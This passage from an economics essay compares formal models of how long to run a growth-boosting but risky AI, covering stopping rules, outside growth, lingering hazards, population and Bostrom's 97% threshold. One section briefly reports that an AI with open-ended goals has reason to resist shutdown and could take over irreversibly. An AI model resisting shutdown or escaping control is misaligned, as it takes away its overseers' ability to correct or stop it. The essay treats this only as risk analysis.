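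The difference between 335 and 328 comes from the factor in front of the derivative, which is e^(−δT) in Jones's model and e^(−(ρ+δ)T) in Houlden's. The bracket and the 1/ρ are the same in both. The value of extending the run therefore has the same sign in both models, but in Houlden's it is multiplied by e^(−ρT) because people have to wait for it. Over 40 years, the gains total 35 units when growth and risk are immediate and 28 units when both are spread out.

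Houlden's post compares Jones's best runs with new ones that change two assumptions, spreading the hazard over time and assuming growth of 2% a year outside the deployment period. Spreading the hazard alone leaves the best run unchanged, so the difference in length comes from the outside growth, apart from a small discrepancy in the case of logarithmic utility. Houlden approximates that case with a curvature of 1.01, which under Jones's rule shortens the 40-year run to 37.

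Growiec and Prettner argue that people who acknowledge a risk of extinction become more impatient and so have less incentive to invest in preventing it. This effect does not change the stopping decision, because the extra impatience appears in the factor outside the bracket, where it shrinks the gain and the loss in the same proportion. Inside the bracket, a higher hazard rate only increases the loss from continuing, so the planner stops sooner.

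The derivative also holds when the hazard rate changes during the run, with the current rate replacing δ inside the bracket. A rising hazard makes the stopping point earlier. A falling hazard can mislead a planner who looks only one year ahead. Suppose that in the logarithmic example the hazard is 2% a year for the first ten years and 0.5% afterwards. On the first day, a year of life is worth 6 years of consumption and the ratio of growth to hazard is 5, so under the rule the planner would not start. Yet a 40-year run is worth 329, compared with 300 for never deploying, because the gains in the later years outweigh the losses in the early ones. In such cases the planner has to compare the value of whole runs, and the discount rate matters again because the losses come before the gains.

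### When the risk comes first and the growth comes later

The extreme case of a falling hazard is one in which all the danger lies in switching the system on. Imagine that the planner chooses how powerful an AI to build. A more powerful system carries a higher chance of immediate catastrophe, but if people survive, it supports more years of rapid growth. A system good for T years of growth has a survival probability of e^(−δT), and all of that risk falls on the first day. Expected welfare is then

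W₁(T) = e^(−δT) · B(T), where B(T) = ∫₀ᵀ e^(−ρt) u(c_t) dt + e^(−ρT) u(c_T)/ρ.

B(T) is the welfare of a world that has survived the gamble. Choosing a slightly more powerful system lowers expected welfare by δB(T), because the extra danger threatens everything from the first day. The same choice adds e^(−ρT)·g·u′(c_T)·c_T/ρ, because the extra growth arrives only at the end of the run. Only the gain is discounted for the T years of waiting, so the discount rate no longer cancels.

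With T = 40 in the logarithmic example, B is 438. One more year of growth loses 4.4 units of welfare and adds only 2.2, so the planner has gone far past the best stopping time. The loss and gain are equal when e^(−0.02T) = 0.733, which gives T = 15.5 years. The total risk is then 14% instead of 33%, and consumption rises less than fivefold instead of 55-fold.

| Length of run | Total risk | Welfare, growth and risk immediate | Welfare, growth and risk spread out | Welfare, risk first and growth later |
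|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| 10 years | 10% | 317 | 315 | 312 |
| 20 years | 18% | 327 | 323 | 313 |
| 30 years | 26% | 333 | 327 | 306 |
| 40 years | 33% | 335 | 328 | 293 |
| 60 years | 45% | 329 | 326 | 261 |

For a ten-year run, the three versions differ by less than 2%. They diverge as the run gets longer, and if the risk comes first, any run of more than about 35 years is worse than never deploying. The curves for the other two versions are much flatter near their best points. Misjudging the best run by 20 years in either direction would lose only a few units of welfare if growth and risk came together, but could make deployment worse than never deploying if the risk came first.

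A more patient planner minds the wait less, so the best run is longer. When the risk comes first, the best run is less than 10 years at a discount rate of 4%, 22 years at 1% and 29 years at 0.5%, and it approaches 40 years as the rate falls to zero. Curvature also matters, mainly because it determines how long the run would be without the wait. With γ = 2, the best run is 4.5 years when growth and risk come together and 3.8 years when the risk comes first. The difference is small because so short a wait involves little discounting.

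If the planner can choose a very small dose, the order of risk and growth affects how far she goes but not whether she begins. At T = 0 there is no wait for growth, so B is u(c₀)/ρ and she starts whenever v(c₀) is below g/δ, as before. The order can reverse the decision to deploy only when the choice is all or nothing, such as a 40-year system or none.

### When a single gamble is a good enough model

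Jones's static model gives the correct best length of run when growth and hazard accrue together at constant rates and both stop when the run ends. It overstates the run's value, but not by enough to change the decision in the example.

Treating the risk as a single gamble also causes little error when the dangerous period is short. The share of welfare lost lies between p·e^(−ρT) and p when flow utility is constant, so the timing of the risk matters little if the length of the period multiplied by the discount rate is small. In Gan's scenario, a 75% risk accumulates over an 18-month takeoff. At a discount rate of 2%, the loss is between 73% and 75% however the hazard varies within those months. A single gamble is therefore accurate enough for the risk, but most of the economic benefit would arrive over the following decades. This is close to the case of risk first and growth later, and a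 model that also made the growth immediate would be far too favourable. Even if 30% growth followed forever, a planner with logarithmic utility and the inputs used above would accept an initial risk of at most 71%.

Jones's second model in *The A.I. Dilemma* has this structure. The planner either adopts the AI permanently or never does, the whole risk comes at adoption, and growth follows year by year. The symbol δ there stands for a one-time probability, so its values are not comparable with a hazard of 1% a year. The planner adopts the AI if that probability is below

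δ* = 1 − (welfare without AI)/(welfare with AI, given survival).

If growth is 10% after adoption and 2% without it, and AI has no effect on mortality, the cutoff is 35% for nearly logarithmic utility, 4.9% for γ = 2 and 1.9% for γ = 3. These figures are similar to the total risks in Jones's static model, but those are the risks of the best run, whereas the cutoff is the risk at which the planner would be just as well off without the AI.

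Patience can make such a planner accept either more or less immediate risk. *The Economics of p(doom)* concludes that a more patient society accepts more immediate risk but requires any certain extinction to come later. With logarithmic utility and 30% growth, lowering the discount rate from 3% to 0.2% raises the tolerable immediate risk from 45% to 88%. It also moves the earliest acceptable date for a certain catastrophe from 42 to 267 years after an AI takeover. However, some of the paper's own results contradict the claim about immediate risk. With a curvature of 1.5, the same change in the discount rate lowers the tolerable immediate risk from 0.28% to 0.08%. Utility then has an upper limit that ordinary growth would eventually approach, so a patient planner gains little by getting there sooner and risks losing a long future.

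Treating the risk as a single gamble fails altogether when the technology runs indefinitely at a constant hazard. Extinction is then certain in the long run, so the gamble would have a 100% probability of catastrophe and the AI a welfare of zero. Spreading the same hazard over time gives a very different result. In the logarithmic example, running the AI forever is worth 6/0.03 + 0.1/0.0009 = 311, which is less than the 328 from stopping after 40 years but more than the 300 from never starting. The average wait for the catastrophe is 100 years, and at a 2% discount rate most of the discounted welfare comes before then. Someone who gives future generations equal weight will find it hard to accept that running the AI forever is better than never deploying it, and in the model it is worse at discount rates below 1.5% a year.

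Which form of risk to use therefore depends partly on how a catastrophe would happen. *The Economics of p(doom)* borrows a distinction from Kasirzadeh (2025) between decisive risks, such as a takeover by a misaligned system, and accumulative ones, such as pollution or a gradual loss of human control. A takeover that succeeds or fails soon after activation resembles a lump of risk at the start. If the system instead behaves well until it acquires some new capability decades later, the lump belongs at that later date, and people will already have enjoyed much of the growth. Accumulative risks should be modelled with a hazard rate, though probably a rising one.

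## When to stop if growth or danger continues without the AI

Jones derives his stopping rule by assuming that once the AI is off, consumption never grows again and nothing else can end the world. Neither assumption is realistic. The planner has less reason to run the AI if the economy would keep growing without it, but she also has less reason to stop if some of the danger would outlast the shutdown.

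### The rule with outside growth

Suppose that consumption grows at the outside rate g0 after the shutdown. During the first year of that period, people enjoy flow utility u(c), and the value of their remaining future rises by g0·c·V′(c) because they are getting richer. Together these make up the yearly return that the discount rate requires on a future worth V:

ρV(c) = u(c) + g0·c·V′(c).

Substituting this into the derivative of the welfare function from the previous section removes u(c) and ρ. The planner should keep running the AI while

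(g − g0)·c·V′(c) > δ·V(c).

The left side is the gain from another year of AI. The term c·V′(c) is the gain in future welfare per proportional rise in consumption, and the planner counts only growth above g0, since the economy would have grown at g0 anyway. The right side is the expected loss, the chance of catastrophe that year multiplied by all future welfare. Growth that would happen without the AI makes the gain smaller and the loss larger.

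With logarithmic utility, V(c) = u(c)/ρ + g0/ρ², where the second term is the value of all later growth, and c·V′(c) = 1/ρ. The two sides are then equal when u(c) + g0/ρ = (g − g0)/δ. Flow utility starts at v(c₀) and rises by g each year, so the best run is

T* = [(g − g0)/δ − g0/ρ − v(c₀)]/g.

If the result is negative, the planner never starts. With AI growth of 10%, outside growth of 2%, a hazard of 1% and a discount rate of 4%, T* is (8 − 0.5 − 6)/0.1, or 15 years, compared with 40 years without outside growth. Counting only the excess growth accounts for 20 of the 25 years' difference, and the more valuable future that the AI puts at risk accounts for the other 5.

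Running the AI for 15 years multiplies consumption by 4.5, with a 14% chance of catastrophe. Without the AI, growth of 2% a year would take 75 years to reach the same level, so the AI brings it forward by 60 years. The 15-year run is worth about as much as a safe, permanent 9% rise in everyone's consumption. On the same measure, Jones's 40-year run is worth only 2%, whereas it would be worth 57% if the economy stagnated without the AI.

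The result is sensitive to both new inputs. Each percentage point of outside growth shortens the best run by 12.5 years, and if outside growth is 3.2%, the planner never runs the AI. The discount rate, which had no effect on Jones's rule, now matters too. At a rate of 2% the best run is 10 years, and at 1% or below the planner never runs the AI. A patient planner gives more weight to the distant future, which would be rich with or without the AI, and running the AI risks losing that future in order to get rich sooner.

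### Why higher curvature rules out deployment

When γ is above 1, the planner stops at the level of consumption c* that satisfies

c*^(γ−1) = [(g − g0)/δ + 1/(γ − 1)] · ρ/(ū·[ρ + (γ − 1)g0]).

For γ = 2 and the same inputs, c* is 9 × 0.667/7, or 0.86. This is below today's US average of 1, so the best length of run is zero years, compared with 4.5 years under Jones's rule.

The main reason is that a head start loses value as everyone gets richer. If γ = 2, the utility from a 1% rise in consumption falls by 2% a year, the same rate at which consumption grows, so the planner discounts the benefit at 6% a year instead of 4%. The planner also counts only the growth beyond what would happen without the AI. Together, these changes reduce the gain from the first year of AI from 2.5 units of welfare to 1.3. The expected loss hardly changes, rising from 1.5 to 1.6, because utility is already near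 its upper limit and later growth adds little.

For the average American, this conclusion holds at any discount rate up to 7%, or 13% if γ = 3. People with half the average consumption would still want the AI to run for about 5 years, down from 11.5.

Houlden found that, at a curvature of 1.01, outside growth of 2% cut the best run from 37 to 15 years. At higher curvature, AI growth of 10% no longer justified any deployment, and the effects were modest when AI growth was 30%. Readers can check these results with the formulas. The table uses a hazard of 1% and a discount rate of 4%.

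| AI growth | γ | Best run, no outside growth | Best run, 2% outside growth | Total risk with outside growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 40 years | 15 years | 14% |
| 10% | 1.01 | 37 years | 13.7 years | 13% |
| 10% | 2 | 4.5 years | none | 0 |
| 10% | 3 | 2.4 years | none | 0 |
| 30% | 1 | 80 years | 72 years | 51% |
| 30% | 2 | 5.0 years | 3.4 years | 3% |
| 30% | 3 | 2.6 years | 1.3 years | 1% |

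The formulas reproduce the result that the AI should not be deployed. At a curvature of 1.01 they give slightly less than Houlden's 15 years, although a discount rate of 5% would bring the figure to 14.7. "Modest" fairly describes the change in years in the 30% cases, but with γ = 3, growth that continues without the AI still halves the length of deployment.

Houlden attributes the small effect at 30% to diminishing marginal utility, since 2% growth means little to people the AI has already made rich. That explanation can't hold for logarithmic utility, because 2% growth then adds the same utility at every income. With logarithmic utility, outside growth shortens the run by (g0/δ + g0/ρ)/g years, so tripling the AI's growth rate g makes the reduction a third as large.

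### Danger that remains after the shutdown

After an AI is switched off, copies of the model may survive, along with its weights (the learned numbers that make it work) and the knowledge of how to build another. This is why Trammell and Aschenbrenner object to treating stagnation as safe. Gan similarly assumes that pausing development removes the danger of advancing to stronger models but not the danger from existing models.

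Let δ0 be the hazard rate that remains after the shutdown. The planner then discounts the future at ρ + δ0, and she keeps running the AI while

(g − g0)·c·V′(c) > (δ − δ0)·V(c).

Only the difference between the two hazard rates counts, because she would face δ0 next year whether or not she stopped. With logarithmic utility, the best run is

T* = [(g − g0)/(δ − δ0) − g0/(ρ + δ0) − v(c₀)]/g.

If half of the 1% hazard persists without the AI, T* is (16 − 0.44 − 6)/0.1, or about 96 years instead of 15. The probability of catastrophe during a run that long is 62%.

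The planner runs the AI for longer only because stopping it reduces the danger by half as much as before. The AI is exactly as dangerous as before while it runs, and the world is more dangerous afterwards. A world that switched off the AI in year 15 would still have a 58% chance of reaching year 96, against 38% for one that ran it throughout, but the planner thinks the extra growth is worth that difference.

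The damage is clearer in expected welfare. In the example, expected welfare is 162.5 if nobody ever builds the AI and it therefore poses no hazard. The next table gives the highest expected welfare the planner can achieve once the AI exists.

| Hazard after shutdown (δ0) | Best run | Risk during the run | Expected welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 years | 14% | 164.7 |
| 0.1% a year | 24 years | 21% | 162.6 |
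| 0.25% a year | 42 years | 34% | 160.9 |
| 0.5% a year | 96 years | 62% | 160.0 |
| 1% a year | never stop | certain in the end | 160.0 |

Welfare falls as the best run gets longer. If deployment leaves behind a permanent hazard of more than about 0.11% a year, the planner would do better never to build the AI. The 96-year answer therefore applies only to a society that already faces the danger and cannot remove it. Such a society may also do best to deploy the AI where it otherwise would not. With γ = 2, for example, an inherited hazard of 0.5% raises the best run from zero to about 5 years. Making a shutdown more complete, such as by destroying the weights, raises welfare and makes the best stopping date earlier.

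Danger from other sources has a much weaker effect. Suppose that asteroids and pandemics add 0.5% a year, with or without the AI. This hazard is the same before and after shutdown, so the difference in hazard between running and stopping is still 1%, and the best run lengthens only from 15 to 15.6 years. *The Economics of p(doom)* finds that a small, constant hazard unrelated to AI would not change its results qualitatively as long as the planner discounts the future. A modeller therefore needs to know both the source and the size of any hazard that remains after shutdown.

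### Whether the planner can stop and keep the gains

All these calculations assume that the planner can switch the AI off whenever she likes. Jones sets aside the question of how anyone would do so. *The Economics of p(doom)* gives reasons to doubt that it would be possible. Competing companies and governments have an incentive to hand more and more decisions to AI, and an AI with almost any open-ended goal has a reason to avoid being switched off. Growiec and Prettner expect an AI takeover of key decisions to be irreversible, because AI capabilities grow so much faster than human ones.

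If the planner can never stop, she has to choose between running the AI forever and never starting. In the logarithmic example, running it forever is worth 6/0.05 + 0.1/0.0025, or 160, less than the 162.5 from never starting. A planned 15-year run is worth 164.7 if the shutdown works. If the AI would keep running forever at the same growth and hazard rates after a failed shutdown, the planner would need at least a 53% chance of success before starting. The required chance may be higher, because an AI that has escaped human control may become more dangerous or stop raising human consumption.

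A shutdown might also destroy some of the wealth that the AI created. In one of Growiec and Prettner's scenarios, the AI stops working after people have come to depend on factories and technologies that they do not understand or know how to maintain. Survivors have to rebuild with their own labour, perhaps from a primitive level and amid violent conflict. A deliberate shutdown could leave people with the same problem.

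Suppose that consumption halves when the AI is turned off and then grows at 2% a year. A planner who is already running the AI should then wait until about year 50 to stop. That plan is worth 160.8, less than never deploying is worth, so she should not have started. In this example, losing a little over a fifth of consumption at the shutdown is enough to make never deploying the better choice. Much like a lasting hazard, dependence on the AI makes it less attractive to start the AI, and also less attractive to stop it once it is running.

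### Rising and falling hazards

The hazard rate may change during the run. In Gan's model, it rises with the AI's capability and falls as safety knowledge accumulates, so it could move in either direction. The planner can still put the current hazard rate into the condition at each date, but this gives the best stopping time only in some cases.

The stopping calculation still works when the hazard rises over time. One of Growiec and Prettner's formulas makes the hazard proportional to the logarithm of consumption, so under steady growth it rises by the same amount every year. Suppose it starts at zero, rises by 0.1 percentage points a year and disappears when the AI is shut down. (In their own version the danger comes from economic growth, so it would persist for as long as people stayed rich.) With the logarithmic inputs used above, the planner should stop after 10.6 years, when the current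 hazard reaches 1.06% a year. The total risk is about 5%. She must use the current rate rather than the average so far. The average is only 0.53%, and using it would lead her to run the AI for another 75 years.

Checking one date at a time works here because once another year stops being worth the risk, no later year can be worth it. People have more to lose as they get richer, and the hazard is rising too. Mathematicians call this the monotone case. *An Elementary Method for the Explicit Solution of Multidimensional Optimal Stopping Problems* (Christensen and Irle, 2017) gives the example of a house seller who pays a fixed cost to wait for each new offer and can still accept earlier ones. The expected gain from another offer falls as the best offer so far improves, so the seller should stop the first time that gain is no larger than the cost. According to *Monotone Multiple Stopping and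 Last-Success Problems* (2026), this one-step rule is optimal in the monotone case whether or not there is a final deadline. A planner who had to end deployment by year 8 would therefore run the AI until then.

With a falling hazard the balance can tip more than once, so the planner has to compare whole runs, as in the earlier example of a hazard that drops from 2% a year to 0.5%. With outside growth included, the ratio of excess growth to hazard on the first day is 4, well below the 6.5 that she requires, so the condition tells her not to start. Whether that is right depends on how long the dangerous period lasts:

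| Length of the 2% period | One-step rule on the first day | Welfare if never deployed | Welfare of the best run once started |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | do not start | 162.5 | 170.6 |
| 10 years | do not start | 162.5 | 161.1 |

In both cases the best run, once started, lasts 95 years. After 5 dangerous years the later gains outweigh the early losses, but after 10 they do not. The condition gives the same result both times because it does not include the future hazard.

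The planner also needs a reliable forecast that the hazard will fall. If she accepts a hazard of 2% a year for five years and it never falls, she has taken a 10% risk of catastrophe for a run she should not have begun. Her best choice then is to stop, since the ratio is still 4 and her future is now worth more.

The same problem can affect numerical work. In August 2025, Houlden reported an error in the code behind the post's calculations of how long to pause before deployment to lower the hazard. The program had stopped at local optima, where any small change made things worse, and missed better plans further away. The corrected calculations showed that some planners should pause after all.

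## What the surviving future is worth

In every stopping condition so far, the expected loss from running the AI is the hazard rate multiplied by the value of the future that a catastrophe would destroy. The planner's answer therefore depends on how long she expects people to live, how many she expects there to be, what dangers she thinks they will still face, and whether she counts those not yet born. The AI can change several of these as well as consumption, and some of the changes justify far more risk than economic growth does.

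### How much risk a richer future justifies

Jones's second model, in which the planner either adopts the AI permanently or never does, shows how the value of the future sets the acceptable risk. She adopts the AI if the one-time probability of extinction, δ, is below the cutoff

δ* = 1 − U(without AI)/U(with AI),

where U is total discounted welfare given survival. Jones counts everyone alive at each date. The population grows at the birth rate b minus the mortality rate m, so the planner in effect discounts the future at ρ − b + m. With today's consumption set to 1 and γ above 1, welfare per person now alive is

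U = ū/(ρ − b + m) − [1/(γ − 1)] · 1/(ρ − b + m + (γ − 1)g).

The first term is what welfare would be if flow utility were at its upper limit, ū, from the first day. The second is the welfare lost because people are not infinitely rich, and this loss shrinks as growth speeds up.

Jones assumes an effective discount rate of 2% (1% for ρ − b and 1% for mortality) and growth of 2% without AI and 10% with it. With γ = 2, the upper limit ū is 7, so the first term is 7/0.02 = 350. The shortfall is 25 without AI and 8.3 with it, so welfare is 325 without AI and 341.7 with it. The cutoff is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%. An AI that made everyone infinitely rich at once, which Jones calls a singularity, would remove the remaining shortfall of 8.3 but raise the cutoff only to 7.1%.

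| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 27% |

At a curvature (γ) of 1.01, utility has an upper limit of 106, compared with 6 today, so the planner would accept almost any gamble for infinite wealth. At 1 or below there is no limit, and the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that a large literature in economics supports values above 1. The 93% figure is also very sensitive to γ, falling to 57% when γ rises from 1.01 to 1.1.

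### Why longer lives count for so much

An AI that could raise growth to 10% a year might also cure cancer and heart disease. Jones represents this by halving the mortality rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. For γ = 2, this raises the cutoff from 4.9% to 29%, a much larger change than infinite consumption produces.

Jones explains that mortality reductions are "in the same units" as existential risk. Extra consumption adds less and less to flow utility as people get richer. But an extra year of life adds a whole year of flow utility, which is what extinction takes away, so the curvature of utility hardly affects the trade-off between lower mortality and existential risk.

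Halving mortality lowers the effective discount rate from 2% to 1.5%, which raises the first term of the formula by a third for any γ. A gamble that offers a third more welfare breaks even at a risk of 25%, because 0.75 × 4/3 = 1. Faster growth accounts for the few percentage points above 25% in the table.

This calculation attributes the whole medical gain to the risky system. If a narrower, safer AI built only for medical research could halve mortality on its own, the mortality rate would be 0.5% with or without the risky system, and the cutoff at γ = 2 would fall back to about 4%. The high cutoffs in the table therefore apply only if there is no safer way to get the same medical gain. In slides from August 2025, Jones lists a focus on narrow AI, such as AI for medical research, among possible ways to reduce the danger.

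### Two opposite effects of a lower discount rate

A planner who cares more about the distant future might be expected to take less risk with it. In Jones's model this is true only if the AI leaves mortality unchanged. The cutoff for a singularity is then

δ* = 1/[1 + (γ − 1)v(c₀)] · 1/[1 + (γ − 1)g₀/(ρ − b + m)].

As the effective discount rate approaches zero, the cutoff does too, because ordinary growth would eventually bring people close to the upper limit of utility anyway.

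If the AI also halves mortality, lower discounting raises the cutoff instead of lowering it. Jones lowers ρ − b from 1% to −0.45%, which makes the effective discount rate 0.55% without the AI and 0.05% with it. At constant flow utility, the future with the AI is then worth 11 times as much as the future without it. With γ = 2, the cutoff for a singularity rises from 30% to 91%. Without the mortality gain, the same change in discounting lowers the cutoff from 7.1% to 3.1%.

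The 91% depends heavily on how the model treats births. Jones holds the birth rate constant, so lower mortality permanently raises the population growth rate. If the pure discount rate ρ is zero, his numbers imply a birth rate of 0.45% a year. The population would then shrink by 0.55% a year without the AI and by 0.05% with it, so much of the AI's value to the planner comes from nearly stopping this decline.

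Jones checks the result with a simpler example in which a fixed number of people are born each year and all live equally long. Doubling the length of life permanently doubles the population, so a planner who does not discount the future accepts a risk of up to 50%. Houlden summarises a version with separate discount rates for later generations and for people's own later years. If the first is zero and the second is 1%, raising life expectancy from 100 to 200 years makes a life worth only a third more, so the cutoff is 25%. Jones gives the same cutoff in slides and adds that it holds even if the social discount rate falls to zero.

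So the same medical advance justifies a risk of 25%, 50% or 91%, depending on assumptions that have little to do with AI. The 91% figure requires a permanent change in population growth, while the other two require only that people live longer.

### When the AI also makes more people

Houlden adds population growth to the model in which the planner chooses how long to run the AI. More people might come from better medicine, from the settlement of other planets, or from digital minds. If the population grows at rate n while the AI runs and stays constant afterwards, expected welfare is proportional to e^(−δT)·e^(nT)·u(c), and the two exponentials merge into e^(−(δ−n)T). The stopping rule becomes

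v(c) = g/(δ − n),

where δ is again a yearly hazard rate. Spreading growth and risk over the run leaves this rule unchanged, for the same reason as before. Each percentage point of population growth cancels a percentage point of hazard, because the planner adds up welfare over people and is indifferent between a larger population and a better chance that the existing one survives.

The cancellation applies only to the planner's accounts. The catastrophe still arrives at the full rate δ, so the longer runs carry much more risk. With AI growth of 10% a year and no growth afterwards, the rule gives:

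| Hazard δ | Population growth n | Best run, γ = 1 | Extinction risk, γ = 1 | Best run, γ = 2 | Extinction risk, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 40 years | 33% | 4.5 years | 4% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 140 years | 75% | 11 years | 10% |
| 1% | 0.9% | 940 years | over 99.9% | 27 years | 23% |
| 1% | 1% | never stop | certain in the end | never stop | certain in the end |
| 2% | 1% | 40 years | 55% | 4.5 years | 9% |

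In the last row, the planner starts an AI that she would have left off without population growth. Once n reaches δ, she never has a reason to stop, at any curvature. With both at 1% a year, the chance of survival after 500 years is 0.7%, but the population in the surviving world has grown 148-fold, so the expected number of people is the same as at the start, and those people are richer.

Houlden connects this to a well-known problem with maximising expected value. A planner who follows that rule should accept a gamble with an even chance of extinction or of slightly more than doubling total welfare, and should accept it again whenever it is offered. Each gamble raises expected welfare, but after ten rounds the chance that anyone is left is 1 in 1,024.

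Physical limits reduce the problem but don't solve it. Population can't grow exponentially forever, because settlers can't travel faster than light and the volume they can reach grows only with the cube of time. The population growth rate then falls as 3/t and drops below a hazard of 1% a year after about 300 years. A planner who followed the rule would still run the AI until then, by which time the chance of survival would have fallen to 5%.

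The planner could instead give additional people less weight. If quadrupling the population only doubled total welfare, n/2 would replace n in the rule, and she would stop after 140 years in the fourth row of the table, assuming logarithmic utility. If she maximised average rather than total welfare, she would ignore n. Both changes make her more cautious, but each rests on a view about the value of creating people that can't be settled with data on wages or risk.

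One commenter on the LessWrong post *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x-risk vs growth* argues that the paper greatly overvalues options that risk extinction, because it leaves out both digital people, who could copy themselves, and the vast resources of space, which extinction would leave unused. That follows if people could eventually reach this larger future without risking extinction. If only the risky AI can bring it about, the digital people raise n, and the optimal level of risk in the model is higher.

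### A danger that never goes away

A large future is valuable only if people are likely to live to see it. If flow utility u and population stay constant and there is no discounting, a constant hazard δ₀ limits the value of the future to u/δ₀. A risk of 20% per century is a hazard of about 0.22% a year, which makes the whole future worth about 450 years of present welfare, however long the planet remains habitable.

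The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Existential Risk Pessimism and the Time of Perils* (2022), uses this limit against a common argument for making extinction prevention an overriding priority. The argument is that the risk of extinction is high and that reducing it has astronomical value. Thorstad shows that in a simple model the first claim undermines the second.

Suppose each century has value v and carries a risk r of extinction. A world that survives the present century can expect a total value of v/r, counting that century. Now suppose a policy removes a fraction f of this century's risk and leaves the risk in later centuries unchanged. It raises the chance of surviving this century by f·r, so it is worth f·r × v/r = f·v, which does not depend on r. A more dangerous world has more risk to remove, but its expected future is shorter in the same proportion. Even a policy that removed all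 of this century's risk would therefore be worth only v, the value of one century.

The usual reply is that the present is a "time of perils", an unusually dangerous period after which the risk will fall to a very low level. People who survive it can then expect a very long future. Thorstad accepts that this would restore the astronomical value, but only if the danger falls both soon and far. The next table applies his model to a policy that removes a tenth of this century's risk when r is 20%:

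| Dangerous period lasts | Later risk per century | Value of the policy, in centuries of present welfare |
|---|---|---|
| for ever | 20% | 0.1 |
| 20 centuries | 1% | 0.13 |
| 20 centuries | 0.01% | 3 |
| 2 centuries | 1% | 1.6 |
| 2 centuries | 0.01% | 160 |

Only the last row comes close to supporting the original argument. Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting such a drop in risk, such as humanity growing wiser or settling other planets. Settlements would help against an asteroid, but a hostile AI could follow people there. Aschenbrenner's 2020 paper, as Jones summarises it, gives an economic reason: societies now have dangerous technology but are not yet rich enough to spend sufficiently on safety.

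The same disagreement affects how much AI risk a patient planner should accept. In Jones's cutoff model with γ = 2, growth of 10% instead of 2%, no effect on mortality, and an effective discount rate of zero, the cutoff is zero if nothing else can end the world. It rises to 0.11% if other dangers that the AI can't influence add a permanent 2% risk per century, and to 1.1% if they add 20%. A planner who expects the time of perils to end by itself should therefore be far more cautious about AI than one who thinks humanity is unlikely to last anyway.

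The conclusion reverses if the AI itself ends the dangerous period. Suppose flow utility is constant at u and the AI would permanently lower the non-AI hazard rate from δ₀ to δ₁. Without discounting, the future is worth u/δ₀ if the planner never adopts the AI and u/δ₁ if she adopts it and survives, so she accepts any one-time risk below 1 − δ₁/δ₀. If the hazard rate falls from 20% to 1% per century, this limit is about 95%. Separately, faster growth might also shorten the dangerous period.

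A cutoff of 95% is a reason to be suspicious of the comparison, which assumes that people must either take the gamble now or face a 20% risk every century forever. If they could build a safer AI fifty years later, a planner who plans over thousands of centuries would gladly wait.

### Counting only people who are alive today

Everyone now alive faces a permanent hazard of death from disease and old age, and about 170,000 people die every day. Bostrom (2026) builds his analysis in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on this hazard. He adopts a person-affecting perspective, which counts only the interests of existing people, and contrasts it with an impersonal one, which counts everyone who might ever live. He therefore rejects the comparison of superintelligence to Russian roulette and compares it instead to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die.

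His simplest model is a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Without it, the average person alive today has about 40 years left. With it, Bostrom assumes that rejuvenation medicine keeps everyone's mortality at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, around 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If the launch kills everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy when

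(1 − x) · 1,400 > 40,

that is, when x is below 97%. In general, with mortality rates m₀ before and m₁ after a successful launch, and weights q₀ and q₁ for the quality of life, the condition is

x < 1 − (q₀·m₁)/(q₁·m₀).

This is Jones's cutoff with no births, no discounting, and flow utility fixed at q₀ or q₁. It has the same form as the 95% result above, with the death rate of individuals in place of the extinction rate of the species. The reasoning about units also applies here, because Bostrom trades years of life for years of life, so diminishing returns to wealth cannot limit the result.

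The 97% threshold depends mostly on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the threshold would be 33%, or 67% if life also became twice as good. Time preference matters almost as much. If people discount their own future at 3% a year, adding that rate to both mortality rates lowers the threshold to 44%. Bostrom also considers people who value each extra year somewhat less than the one before. His later models represent this with a mild curvature of 0.26, which would lower the threshold only from 97% to 93%.

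Those later models address a more realistic choice because they let the planner delay the launch while safety improves. Bostrom states the simple model's conclusion with different confidence in two versions of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. In the working paper, he writes that it "becomes clear" that individual life expectancy is higher if superintelligence arrives reasonably soon, but in the forum version he calls this only plausible.

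Counting future people does not automatically make the planner more cautious. The table below compares launching an AI now with never launching it, assuming its only benefit is to extend life to 1,400 years. For people not yet born, the table uses the current world life expectancy at birth, about 73 years.

| Who counts | Assumption | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|
| People now alive | no discounting | 97% |
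| People now alive | discount rate of 3% | 44% |
| Everyone, including future people | same number of births each year, no discounting | 95% |
| Everyone, including future people | constant population, no discounting | 0 |

In the third row, longer lives eventually make the population 19 times as large. In the fourth, births fall enough to keep the population the same size as it would be without longer lives. In that case, a planner who simply adds up welfare gains nothing from longevity and refuses any risk of extinction, because she regards one person who lives for 1,400 years as equivalent to a succession of people who live for 73 years each. Many would dispute that equivalence.

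The two perspectives differ more consistently over delay. Many existing people would die during a 40-year delay and lose their only chance at a much longer life. From the impersonal perspective, 40 years is a tiny part of the future. Bostrom notes that his 2003 work showed that very long delays can be worthwhile from that perspective if they reduce existential risk.

### The dispute over the 97% threshold

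The most pointed criticism concerns a footnote in which Bostrom says that the probability of doom can be read more generally as the expected fraction of humanity that the launch would kill. The model then treats a 97% chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 97% of people, with 1,400 years of life for the rest. Critics in an online discussion of the paper argued that almost everyone would find the second option monstrous. Anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think the first is worse, because under the second the surviving 3% could rebuild and have descendants, so if the second option is unacceptable, the first is too.

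Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only that life expectancy would rise at risks up to 97% under the stated assumptions, not that such a risk is acceptable. The model leaves out fairness and the diminishing value of extra years. He added that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from allowing technology to advance, even when the two match on some measure of outcomes. A lottery also produces radically unequal results despite giving people equal chances, which matters to those who care about equality of outcomes.

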